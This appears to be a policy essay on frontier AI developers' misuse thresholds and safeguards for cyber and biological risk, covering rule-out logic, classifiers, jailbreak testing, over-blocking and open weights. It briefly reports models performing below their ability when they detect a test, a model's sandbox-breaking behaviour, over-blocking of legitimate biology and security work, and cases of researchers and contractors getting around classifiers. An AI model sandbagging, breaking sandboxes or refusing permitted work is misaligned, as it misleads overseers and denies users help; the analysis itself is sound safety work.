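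Anthropic never finalised a cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, stated that models able to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks might pose serious risks, but that the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards were still unclear. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category without resolving either question. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, but it is not obliged to act on any result.

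Anthropic kept its higher biological threshold but rewrote it in May 2026. The old version covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In April, in its published document on the testing of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that, read literally, many models already gave such teams "significant help", but argued that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. A model now meets the threshold only if it can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new version also lowers the level of harm required, since the weapon need only be capable of causing an event comparable to COVID-19.

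The old wording of Anthropic's threshold was too loose to be useful, since a good search engine also gives experts significant help. But Anthropic identified the problem only when a literal reading would have had consequences, and no regulator had to approve the change. This makes it easy to suspect that Anthropic changed the threshold because its models had reached it.

### Two models in April 2026

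Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, added safeguards, started a trusted access programme and published the test results. Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, according to Anterola and colleagues, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

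Anterola and colleagues say that similar abilities led to different responses here because only one company had made a commitment. That is true of the formal process, but OpenAI had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February, so GPT-5.5 continued an existing practice. Anthropic had no threshold, yet it offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, a tighter restriction than OpenAI placed on GPT-5.5.

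The missing threshold also meant that Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking its own policy, and outsiders would have had no promise to hold it to. More recently, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company is holding back its next model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei says he may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Here too there is no published standard, so nobody else can judge whether progress is sufficient.

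### Proof of danger or proof of safety

A developer can use rule-in or rule-out logic to decide when a model needs strong safeguards. Under rule-in logic, the developer adds them once evidence shows that the model is dangerous. Rule-out logic requires them unless evidence shows that the model is not dangerous, so the developer also adds them when the evidence is unclear. Doctors use both approaches when they keep a patient with chest pain in hospital, as they often do, until tests rule out a heart attack, but do not start chemotherapy until tests confirm cancer.

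Suppose developers test 100 models, of which ten are dangerous. A rule-out policy catches all ten but also puts unnecessary safeguards on 60 harmless models. A rule-in policy catches four, misses six and burdens only five harmless models. Each set of unnecessary safeguards costs $100 million. The better policy depends on the expected harm from each dangerous model that slips through:

| Policy | Total cost if each miss costs $500 million | Total cost if each miss costs $10 billion |
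|---|---|---|
| Rule out | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Rule in | $3.5 billion | $60.5 billion |

Rule-in logic therefore suits most fraud. It is also practical there because early cases provide evidence of danger and the developer can add safeguards within weeks. With biological weapons, a deliberate epidemic could be the first conclusive evidence of the danger.

Anthropic explicitly adopted rule-out logic in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold. Under the version of its policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current policy instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that the model, with its safeguards in place, will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to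 cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for known weapons but does not guarantee it.

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability, so it paused whatever internal work with the model did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Further tests resolved the uncertainty, and less than four weeks after the pause, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI released the model that day with stronger protections. In biology, uncertainty about whether models have reached a threshold has lasted much longer.

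### How Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections

Anthropic calls its packages of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. Before May 2025, Anthropic had released every model under the weaker ASL-2 because it judged each one far enough from the biological threshold. It first activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

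The evidence included the two-day planning trial described earlier, in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, by Anthropic's calculation. That was below the company's threshold for concern of 2.8 times, and every plan contained critical failures. Each result would have given someone applying rule-in logic a good reason to leave the protections off.

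Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, a step it called precautionary and provisional. It said it had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold requiring them, but could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models.

That was a sensible reading of a result so close to the threshold. Suppose the trial's standard error was 0.5, an invented but plausible figure for a small study. If nothing else is known, a measured uplift of 2.53 then leaves almost a 30 percent chance that the true uplift was above 2.8. That result would not satisfy a rule that requires proof of danger, and it would fall far short of one that requires proof of safety.

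The critical failures offer limited reassurance because participants had only two days, while a real group could spend months finding its mistakes and asking the model again. On the other hand, a plan without errors on paper could still fail in the laboratory. The 2.8 figure only compares scores on a written plan, so it is also less solid than it looks.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of ASL-3 in version 2.2 of its policy, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unprotected model, and that this was more likely to happen if someone found a way around its safeguards than if someone stole the model. This is a fair argument about novices, but relaxing the standard so soon before having to meet it naturally raises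 questions.

OpenAI reached a similar decision that August. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help novices create biological weapons, but treated the model as High capability as a precaution. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold. The published wording does not show whether Gemini was less helpful or Google DeepMind required stronger evidence.

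No incident had settled the earlier doubt about Anthropic's models, but in September 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5.1 did have the abilities described in the lower threshold. By then it had changed what it would do when a model crossed a threshold. Its original policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 dropped the automatic pause. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that one reason was that biological tests were ambiguous and could neither rule out a high risk nor prove it. That made the thresholds a poor basis for persuading governments and rival companies to act together.

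### What stands in for incidents in biology

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories and were chosen to be hard to look up. Virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. Anterola and colleagues give GPT-5.5 about 52 percent, while other published scores from early 2026 range from 55 to 61 percent. On any of these figures, the best models score more than twice as high as the experts.

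The test is good evidence that a model can give expert-level advice on a written problem, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could describe the problem accurately enough to get that advice, or could follow it. Higher scores also don't make the models better virologists than the people who scored 22 percent. Those people do laboratory work for a living, so someone with great practical skill can score low, and a high score may not require much of that skill.

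Trials with people give more direct evidence of how much a model helps. In 2024 researchers at RAND had teams plan a biological attack, some with the language models of the time and some with only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Anthropic later ran trials in which participants wrote detailed technical protocols, and set a threshold of twice the score of people without the model. Anterola and colleagues report that participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, apparently in a different trial from the one that gave 2.53, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful than its predecessor.

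The randomised laboratory trial described earlier, which the research group Active Site ran with 153 novices, found no significant benefit from AI on the core tasks. People in the AI group did somewhat better on several individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Another approach is to ask people for probabilities. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1.5 percent when the experts were asked to suppose that an AI model matched a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts expected no model to do this until after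 2030, but further testing showed that one already had by April 2025.

That error makes the forecasts less reliable, but it is hard to say whether they are too high or too low. People whose predictions about the technology were off by at least five years may have misjudged its consequences too. They may also have imagined that a model with such a score would be far more capable in practice than the real one was.

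A 2026 study consulted 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants see a summary of each other's answers and can revise their own. A panel six times as large is less sensitive to a few eccentric answers. But biosecurity experts read much of the same research and none has seen an AI-assisted epidemic, so averaging their answers won't remove any error they share.

### Why the tests disagree

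Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things. Models do very well on written questions, fairly well at improving written plans, and much less well at helping beginners complete laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues conclude that models have greatly reduced the shortage of information, but that their overall effect on a complete project remains small and uncertain.

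The studies also used different models. RAND's teams used systems released before 2024, Active Site's novices used systems from mid-2025, and the models that scored above 50 percent on the virology test are from 2026. Comparing the laboratory trial with the latest test scores therefore means comparing different generations of AI as well as different kinds of task.

Active Site's trial was also too small to detect a fairly large effect on the main result. About 7 percent of the people who had only the internet completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled that to about 13 percent, a trial with about 76 people in each group would have found a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. To find it four times out of five, the researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group. The trial is decent evidence against a tenfold effect, but it cannot rule out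 a doubling, the size of effect that Anthropic treated as a warning in its protocol trials.

Anthropic's own trials have a similar weakness. The scores of 1.82 and 1.97 come from small samples and have no published margins of error, so the apparent rise and the later dip may be noise. Another possible explanation for the dip is that recent models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and may then perform below their real ability.

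Newer trials mostly concern experts and Anthropic's higher threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the November 2026 results for Mythos 5.2. Across two exercises, 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours available without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

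These figures suggest that the models save experts more and more time without yet giving them the judgement to produce a workable result. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant. The participants' view that they could not have managed without a model is much weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without one. Because the teams were specialists, the trial also does not show whether a 2026 model would have helped the novices in Active Site's laboratory.

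Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the higher threshold, but objects that Anthropic has not explained what score would. The objection is serious because each model does a little better than the one before, and without a score fixed in advance, Anthropic can always decide that the latest improvement is too small to matter.

### A threshold based on expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola and colleagues, July 2026) tries to set a common minimum standard for all developers. It uses the formula described earlier, *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is their chance of success and *h* is the average harm from a success. The harm AI adds is this product with AI minus the product without it, summed over all types of attack.

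For example, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000. The annual harm is $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 6 percent, the harm becomes $144 million, so the model adds $44 million. The paper then multiplies the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. The factor is lower if only vetted users have access, and can be higher for open weights. If vetting reduced exposure to a tenth, the model would add $4.4 million.

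Anterola and colleagues calculate, from their own estimates of the inputs, that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year. A developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to bring this harm below $1 billion. They don't claim that any existing trusted access programme achieves that.

The $67.9 billion total is very uncertain. It depends on an estimate of $500 billion for worldwide cyber harm, and if the true figure were $100 billion, the added harm would be about $13.6 billion. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. However, about $50 billion of the total comes from phishing and other common crimes, and even if defenders prevented all of that, some $18 billion would remain. The conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion in harm is therefore more reliable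 than the total, although it still depends on guesses about how much AI helps attackers.

The test looks for an AI model that can take over a company's network by itself, but almost three quarters of the estimated harm comes from common crimes that do not require this ability. The $1 billion benchmark also fits the estimate poorly, because it comes from California's definition of a catastrophe, which applies to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small ones. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and do not base their proposed threshold on the dollar figures.

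The proposed minimum threshold for cyber offence is based on the jump in the spring of 2026, when models first completed the AI Security Institute's entire simulated attack. A model would reach the threshold with any success rate that testers can distinguish from zero, with the number of runs and the computing budget fixed in advance. Models do better when they can work for longer, so a developer could make a dangerous model look safe by setting a small budget. In one study, raising the budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

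The statistical rule that Anterola and colleagues use to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the threshold does not work. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. One success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.3 percent, and two successes give about 2.5 percent. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1 percent would fix this, and GPT-5.5 would still have triggered the threshold with the two successes in ten that they report.

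For biological weapons, the same equation gives no definite result. The number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate, and the harm is hypothetical. Analysts can correct a bad estimate of cyber harm by comparing it with crime surveys and breach reports, but they have no such data for an epidemic that has never happened. Anterola and colleagues do not put numbers on the attempts or the harm, and they propose no usable minimum threshold.

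Instead they describe what such a threshold would look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps with the practical parts of a project, where they think the main obstacles lie, and a computer would combine the estimates many times to reflect their uncertainty. The threshold would be crossed if, for example, at least a tenth of the results showed the model doubling the chance of success. This follows rule-out logic, since developers would have to act on a 10 percent chance of danger. The method lacks a set of expert estimates that covers a whole project and that several companies accept.

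Righetti's model estimates expected harm in biology using the same basic structure, with numbers for every part of it, but no data will show within a few years whether those numbers are wrong. Until somebody finds a better source of evidence, whether safeguards are required depends on which kind of logic is used. Under rule-in logic, a lack of evidence means that no threshold is ever crossed and no safeguards follow, whereas under rule-out logic strong safeguards are the default.

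### Safety margins, testing and the two kinds of error

A developer tests a model on one day, and people use it for months afterwards with better tools and techniques. It therefore needs to act some distance before the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months and a fixed buffer, so that a model would need about six times as much effective compute before it became dangerous. (Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.)

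Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough for a precise figure. It also extended the testing interval to six months, or to a fourfold increase in effective compute if that came sooner, after finding that the three-month schedule had teams running tests often when they could have been improving them. Anthropic disclosed at the time that one round of tests had finished three days late, and that some had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The current policy requires a general risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever the company releases a significantly more capable model.

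In cyber, developers can estimate the safety margin from the pace of progress. If an ability doubles every *d* months and a developer tests every *t* months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) between tests. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows 2.4-fold in six months and 1.6-fold in three. A developer that considered ten-hour tasks dangerous would need to act once models could complete tasks of about four hours if it tested twice a year, or about six hours if it tested every quarter. Acting even earlier would be wise, because the models of spring 2026 were above the trend.

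Developers can also afford to prove that a model is safe in cyber. If a model fails all of ten simulated attacks, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. If it fails all of 300, a rate above 1 percent can be ruled out. A typical run on the institute's hardest network cost $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000, a trivial sum for a leading developer.

No such calculation is possible for biology. Anthropic's trials gave 1.82, then 1.97, then a slightly worse result, which is no basis for a growth rate. More frequent testing would help little if developers simply repeated the written tests on which models already beat experts. Larger laboratory trials would be much more informative, but newer models may be in use before the results come out. A developer could deal with the delay by keeping its safeguards on during the trial and relaxing them only if the results are reassuring.

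Feedback from mistakes also differs between the domains. If a developer underestimates a model's usefulness for fraud, victims complain and investigators find the accounts involved. If it overestimates the danger, legitimate users complain, so it learns of both errors and can correct either. In biology, scientists complain promptly when a classifier blocks harmless work, but a developer that has underestimated the danger may hear nothing until an attack. Nearly all the feedback therefore favours loosening the safeguards.

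Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85 percent because too many of them were harmless. It kept the blocks on work such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been right, since unnecessary blocks deny users help with harmless work and the most dangerous subjects stayed off limits. Anthropic can count the harmless requests that now get through, but it has to search for dangerous ones to find out whether any get through as well.

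## How strong safeguards must be before release

Suppose people make 1,000 malicious attempts a year to misuse a model, and its safeguards stop 99 percent of them, so ten get through. If each of the ten is a $10,000 fraud, victims lose $100,000 a year, and the developer can study the cases and improve the safeguards the next month. If each of the ten instead has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 1 percent. To cut that risk to 0.01 percent, the safeguards would have to stop 99.99 percent of attempts, letting through only one every ten years.

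With fraud, a developer can release the model and adjust the safeguards as cases appear. A month at the original setting costs victims about $8,000, and the developer learns from each case what to fix. With the catastrophe, waiting for cases would teach the developer almost nothing, because a year would probably pass without one whether the safeguards stopped 99 percent of attempts or 99.99 percent. The developer therefore needs good evidence before release that the safeguards are strong enough. It can still improve them afterwards, for example when a researcher reports a way around them that nobody has yet used for harm.

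How strong safeguards must be depends on how many people try to get past them. If there are *N* attempts a year, each one that gets through has a chance *c* of causing a catastrophe, and the highest acceptable yearly risk is *R*, the safeguards can let through at most a fraction *R*/(*N* × *c*) of the attempts. The table keeps *c* at one in 1,000 and *R* at one in 10,000. The last column, calculated with the rule of three, shows how many test attacks the safeguards would have to stop, without a single failure, to establish with 95 percent confidence that they meet this limit.

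| Malicious attempts a year | Share the safeguards must stop | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 300 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 30,000 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. According to Mowshowitz, the estimates that Anthropic cited in August for the chance of a catastrophe from novel weapons ranged from one in 20,000 per decade to one in 50. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, so the share of attempts that safeguards can acceptably let through is uncertain by the same factor.

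The test results also predict real-world performance only if real attackers behave like the testers. In practice, attackers look for something that works and then reuse it or pass it on. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a whole class of requests that its safeguards should block. A system could block all 30,000 test attacks and still fail against anyone who has a universal jailbreak. Developers therefore also pay skilled people to look for one. This produces a judgement about how hard they looked, which is difficult to express as a percentage.

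### What each layer can do

Developers use several layers of safeguards because none is close to 99.99 percent effective by itself. The cheapest is training a model to refuse harmful requests. This works only if the model can recognise the harm from the conversation, which is difficult with fraud because a scammer's message can look like a salesperson's. Refusal rates also vary widely between developers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models from ten developers on biology prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public. The refusal rates of the most and least cautious models differed by more than 90 percentage points.

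Classifiers are easier to improve because a developer can retrain one in weeks without changing the main model. They work best when the dangerous material is narrow and recognisable, as with known biological weapons. They are much less useful against misuse like the dating network, where each conversation looked like ordinary role-play.

With trusted access, the developer judges the person instead of the request. This suits both security work and biology, where the same request can be harmless from one user and dangerous from another. According to The Irish Times, Amodei said at a Claude science event in June 2026 that pharmaceutical companies already have protocols for handling dangerous biological material, which AI developers could build on. But vetting fails if someone steals a vetted customer's account, and it offers little protection against a trained insider such as the suspect in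 the anthrax letters.

Account monitoring is slower, but it can reveal patterns across many conversations. After studying the 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk attackers. It also now keeps business customers' traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to find attacks spread over many requests. That is long enough for most frauds, but a biological project might take a year. By the time an investigator became suspicious, Anthropic would have deleted most of the early conversations unless it already had a reason to keep them.

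A developer can also withdraw a hosted model quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of the company's models, three days after their release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Public access to one of them, Fable 5, returned on 1 July. Withdrawing a model that quickly would limit the losses from a fraud that grows month by month, but it would not affect a disease that was already spreading.

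Some checks lie outside AI. Banks can freeze payments, and companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. These checks work whichever model an attacker used, even if the attacker used none. They also reduce the share of attempts that the developer's safeguards must stop. If DNA screening stopped nine in ten of the attempts that got past the model's safeguards in the opening example, the safeguards would need to stop only 99.9 percent of attempts, if the two kinds of failure were independent.

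In an interview with RAND, Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, describes a similar plan to prevent a pandemic-scale biological attack. It combines controls on information and materials, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace its source. Guerra thinks safeguards on models might stop a lone attacker but would not slow down a sophisticated state. The prospect of being traced might deter such a state.

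### ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are the main example of safeguards against biological misuse. Under the weaker ASL-2 standard, Anthropic trains models to refuse harmful requests and gives outsiders a way to report flaws. ASL-3 adds classifiers that check conversations in real time and other systems that review them later. Staff vet customers who want an exemption from the classifiers. Anthropic also rewards researchers for finding jailbreaks and searches for any already circulating. It guards the model's weights because a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

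Anthropic doesn't expect the classifiers to be unbeatable. Its current policy recommends that developers make a strong case that attackers cannot get around their safeguards reliably and for long. To see why this might be enough, suppose a group needs 50 separate pieces of help with a biological weapons project, and the classifiers let through one dangerous request in ten. The group would have to make about 500 requests. The classifiers would block about 450, giving Anthropic many chances to notice the account.

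Mowshowitz objects to the emphasis on universal jailbreaks, because a group might be held back by only one or a few problems that a single conversation could solve. In the same example, a group that needed one answer would make about ten requests, and the nine blocked ones might look like a student's curiosity. The objection is a good one if attackers mostly lack a few specific facts, but weaker if they lack general competence and need help for months. The trials with novices don't show which is more common.

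Protection against theft has limits too. Mowshowitz points out that ASL-3 security isn't meant to keep out nation states. Anthropic itself recommends that the industry adopt much stronger security once a model can replace scarce weapons specialists.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The original ASL-3 classifiers had covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that this was no longer certain to be enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research and the models had become better at real scientific tasks.

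Anthropic released Fable 5 with very strict biology safeguards and loosened them later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knew this would frustrate biologists but accepted it because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Holding back the whole model until the classifiers were more precise would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. For fraud, a developer would usually start with looser safeguards and tighten them later.

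### Why Anthropic restricted a model over cyberattacks

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies responsible for critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), the programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in early June.

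On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strict classifiers, while Claude Mythos 5 was for Glasswing members and had the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards still on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps this division and invites organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

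This was a lot of caution for a graded domain, where a developer can usually learn from small incidents. One reason is that a self-spreading attack on shared software might not follow smaller incidents. Another is the number of people who would attempt misuse. Anthropic expects criminals to work hard at getting around its cyber safeguards because doing so is profitable. If criminals made 500,000 attempts a year and each success cost a victim $20,000, safeguards that stopped 99 percent would still allow $100 million in losses. Safeguards may therefore have to be very strong even if no single attack is a catastrophe.

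The best reason for the restriction is probably that it could give defenders time to fix flaws. The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, attackers who later get a similar model can't exploit that flaw. A delay of a few months can therefore bring lasting protection. Biologists can also use a delay, for example to work on vaccines, but they can't fix the human body's weaknesses nearly as fast.

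The restriction was also temporary. Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. It released Fable 5 nine weeks later, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the release.

When Fable's classifiers block a cyber request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, so users can still get some help. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic describing that model as "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview". Users therefore lose access to what is new about Fable but keep abilities that the public already had. This is a reasonable compromise if Anthropic can watch how people misuse the older abilities and respond. However, Fable's safeguards do little to reduce the harm criminals were already causing with weaker models.

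### How the safeguards have performed

Safeguards are generally stronger against biological misuse than against other kinds of harmful request, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but those for biological misuse were becoming harder to find. The time its experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two models released six months apart.

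Anthropic has since put much more work into cyber safeguards. A public bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5's safeguards in more than 1,000 hours. When one of Anthropic's partners sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, it complied with none of them. But Anthropic also reports that AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. In biology, AISI has been much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts that even AISI is close to the limit of what a skilled attacker could do. The bug bounty's result is weak evidence that the safeguards are strong if the most skilled testers did not take part.

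The government's order of 12 June followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to help find software flaws. Anthropic considered this a minor case. Its classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it judged that the researchers had got only into that margin. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. That rate would be high enough for the fraud in the opening example but far too low for the catastrophe.

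A safeguard can also fail because nobody has connected it. This happened for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. The Next Web reports that the roughly 50,000 people with access generated around 133 million exchanges without the classifiers meant to block biological weapons content. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic says many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

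Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the safety-testing transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of transcripts might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most conversations were short.

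The number of people involved supports that view. At Righetti's highest assumed rate of 0.3 would-be attackers per million people per year, a random group of 50,000 would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of including one in a year. But contractors are not a random group if an attacker can apply for the job, and Anthropic admits that an attacker could probably have been hired.

A small gap can greatly weaken a very strong safeguard. Suppose the classifiers stop 99.99 percent of the attempts they see, but one attempt in 1,000 comes through a route they don't cover. About 0.11 percent of all attempts then succeed, eleven times as many as the classifiers alone would allow. Improving the classifiers would then hardly help, and the developer would do more good by searching for other gaps. Anthropic says its discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

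In another failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed the route the same day.

### What over-blocking costs

Classifiers can block many more harmless requests than malicious ones because malicious requests are so rare. Suppose that ten requests in a million are malicious, and that a classifier catches all ten but wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000. It blocks about 1,010 requests, and 99 percent of them are harmless. If the developer widens the safety margin to be surer of catching the ten, the classifier may block thousands more harmless requests.

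At Fable 5's launch, the safeguards activated in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Those sessions were concentrated among a few professions, so the average understates how often the safeguards affected people in them. If 3 percent of sessions concern biology, for example, a developer could block every question biologists ask about their field and affect only 3 percent of sessions.

Anthropic said in August that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, even after that month's large cut in biology blocks, because the classifiers covered virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Much valuable medical work is in these fields. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril was developed from a component of snake venom. Nobody has published an estimate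 of how many projects the blocks have delayed, so we can't compare the harm from these delays with the lives that the safeguards might save.

Security workers have had similar trouble. In SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's security unit, says Fable refused any request remotely connected with cybersecurity, even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. During the break-in at Hugging Face, restrictions like these led the company's defenders to use a Chinese open model.

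Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability "barely moves the needle" for the industry when only 200 organisations have it. This may be too pessimistic, since some of the 200 maintain software that millions of people use. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used Anthropic's models to harden its software, and one of its engineers says Mythos 5.2 found flaws at roughly twice the rate of the previous version. Small companies with their own code don't get this help unless they can get access too.

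One test gives a rough idea of what defenders lose when they must use a weaker model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws, while Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3 percent. The weaker model missed almost twice as many. The flaws were already public, so the difference could be larger or smaller for new ones.

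Over-blocking has fallen quickly. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the classifiers have become better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones, and the earlier over-blocking was partly a result of releasing the model before the classifiers were ready. Outsiders can check the number of blocks much more easily than the claim about robustness.

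### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't retrain the classifiers, ban a user or withdraw the model. Suppose a hosted model adds 1 percent a year to the risk of a catastrophe, and the developer discovers this and withdraws it after three months. The total added risk is about 0.25 percent. If the developer had published the weights, the risk would continue, and over ten years it would come to almost 10 percent. To keep the ten-year total at 0.25 percent, the published model would have to be about forty times safer per year from the start. (The difference is smaller if equally dangerous models would have become available anyway.)

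The built-in safeguards of open models offer little protection. Guerra and other researchers at RAND tested several open models in 2026 and found them comparable in ability to the leading models. Removing the safeguards was easy and cheap, and Guerra says that many capable groups could do it. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researchers could modify all 21 open models they tested to get around their protections. Guerra stresses that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, since the attackers would still have to get materials and then make, test and release a weapon.

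Developers of open models have the most reason to test before release, but most do little of the testing researchers recommend. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for evaluating such models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

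Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one precaution that remains in effect after a model's weights are published. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did this with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the published model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Someone with suitable data may also be able to train the missing material back in.

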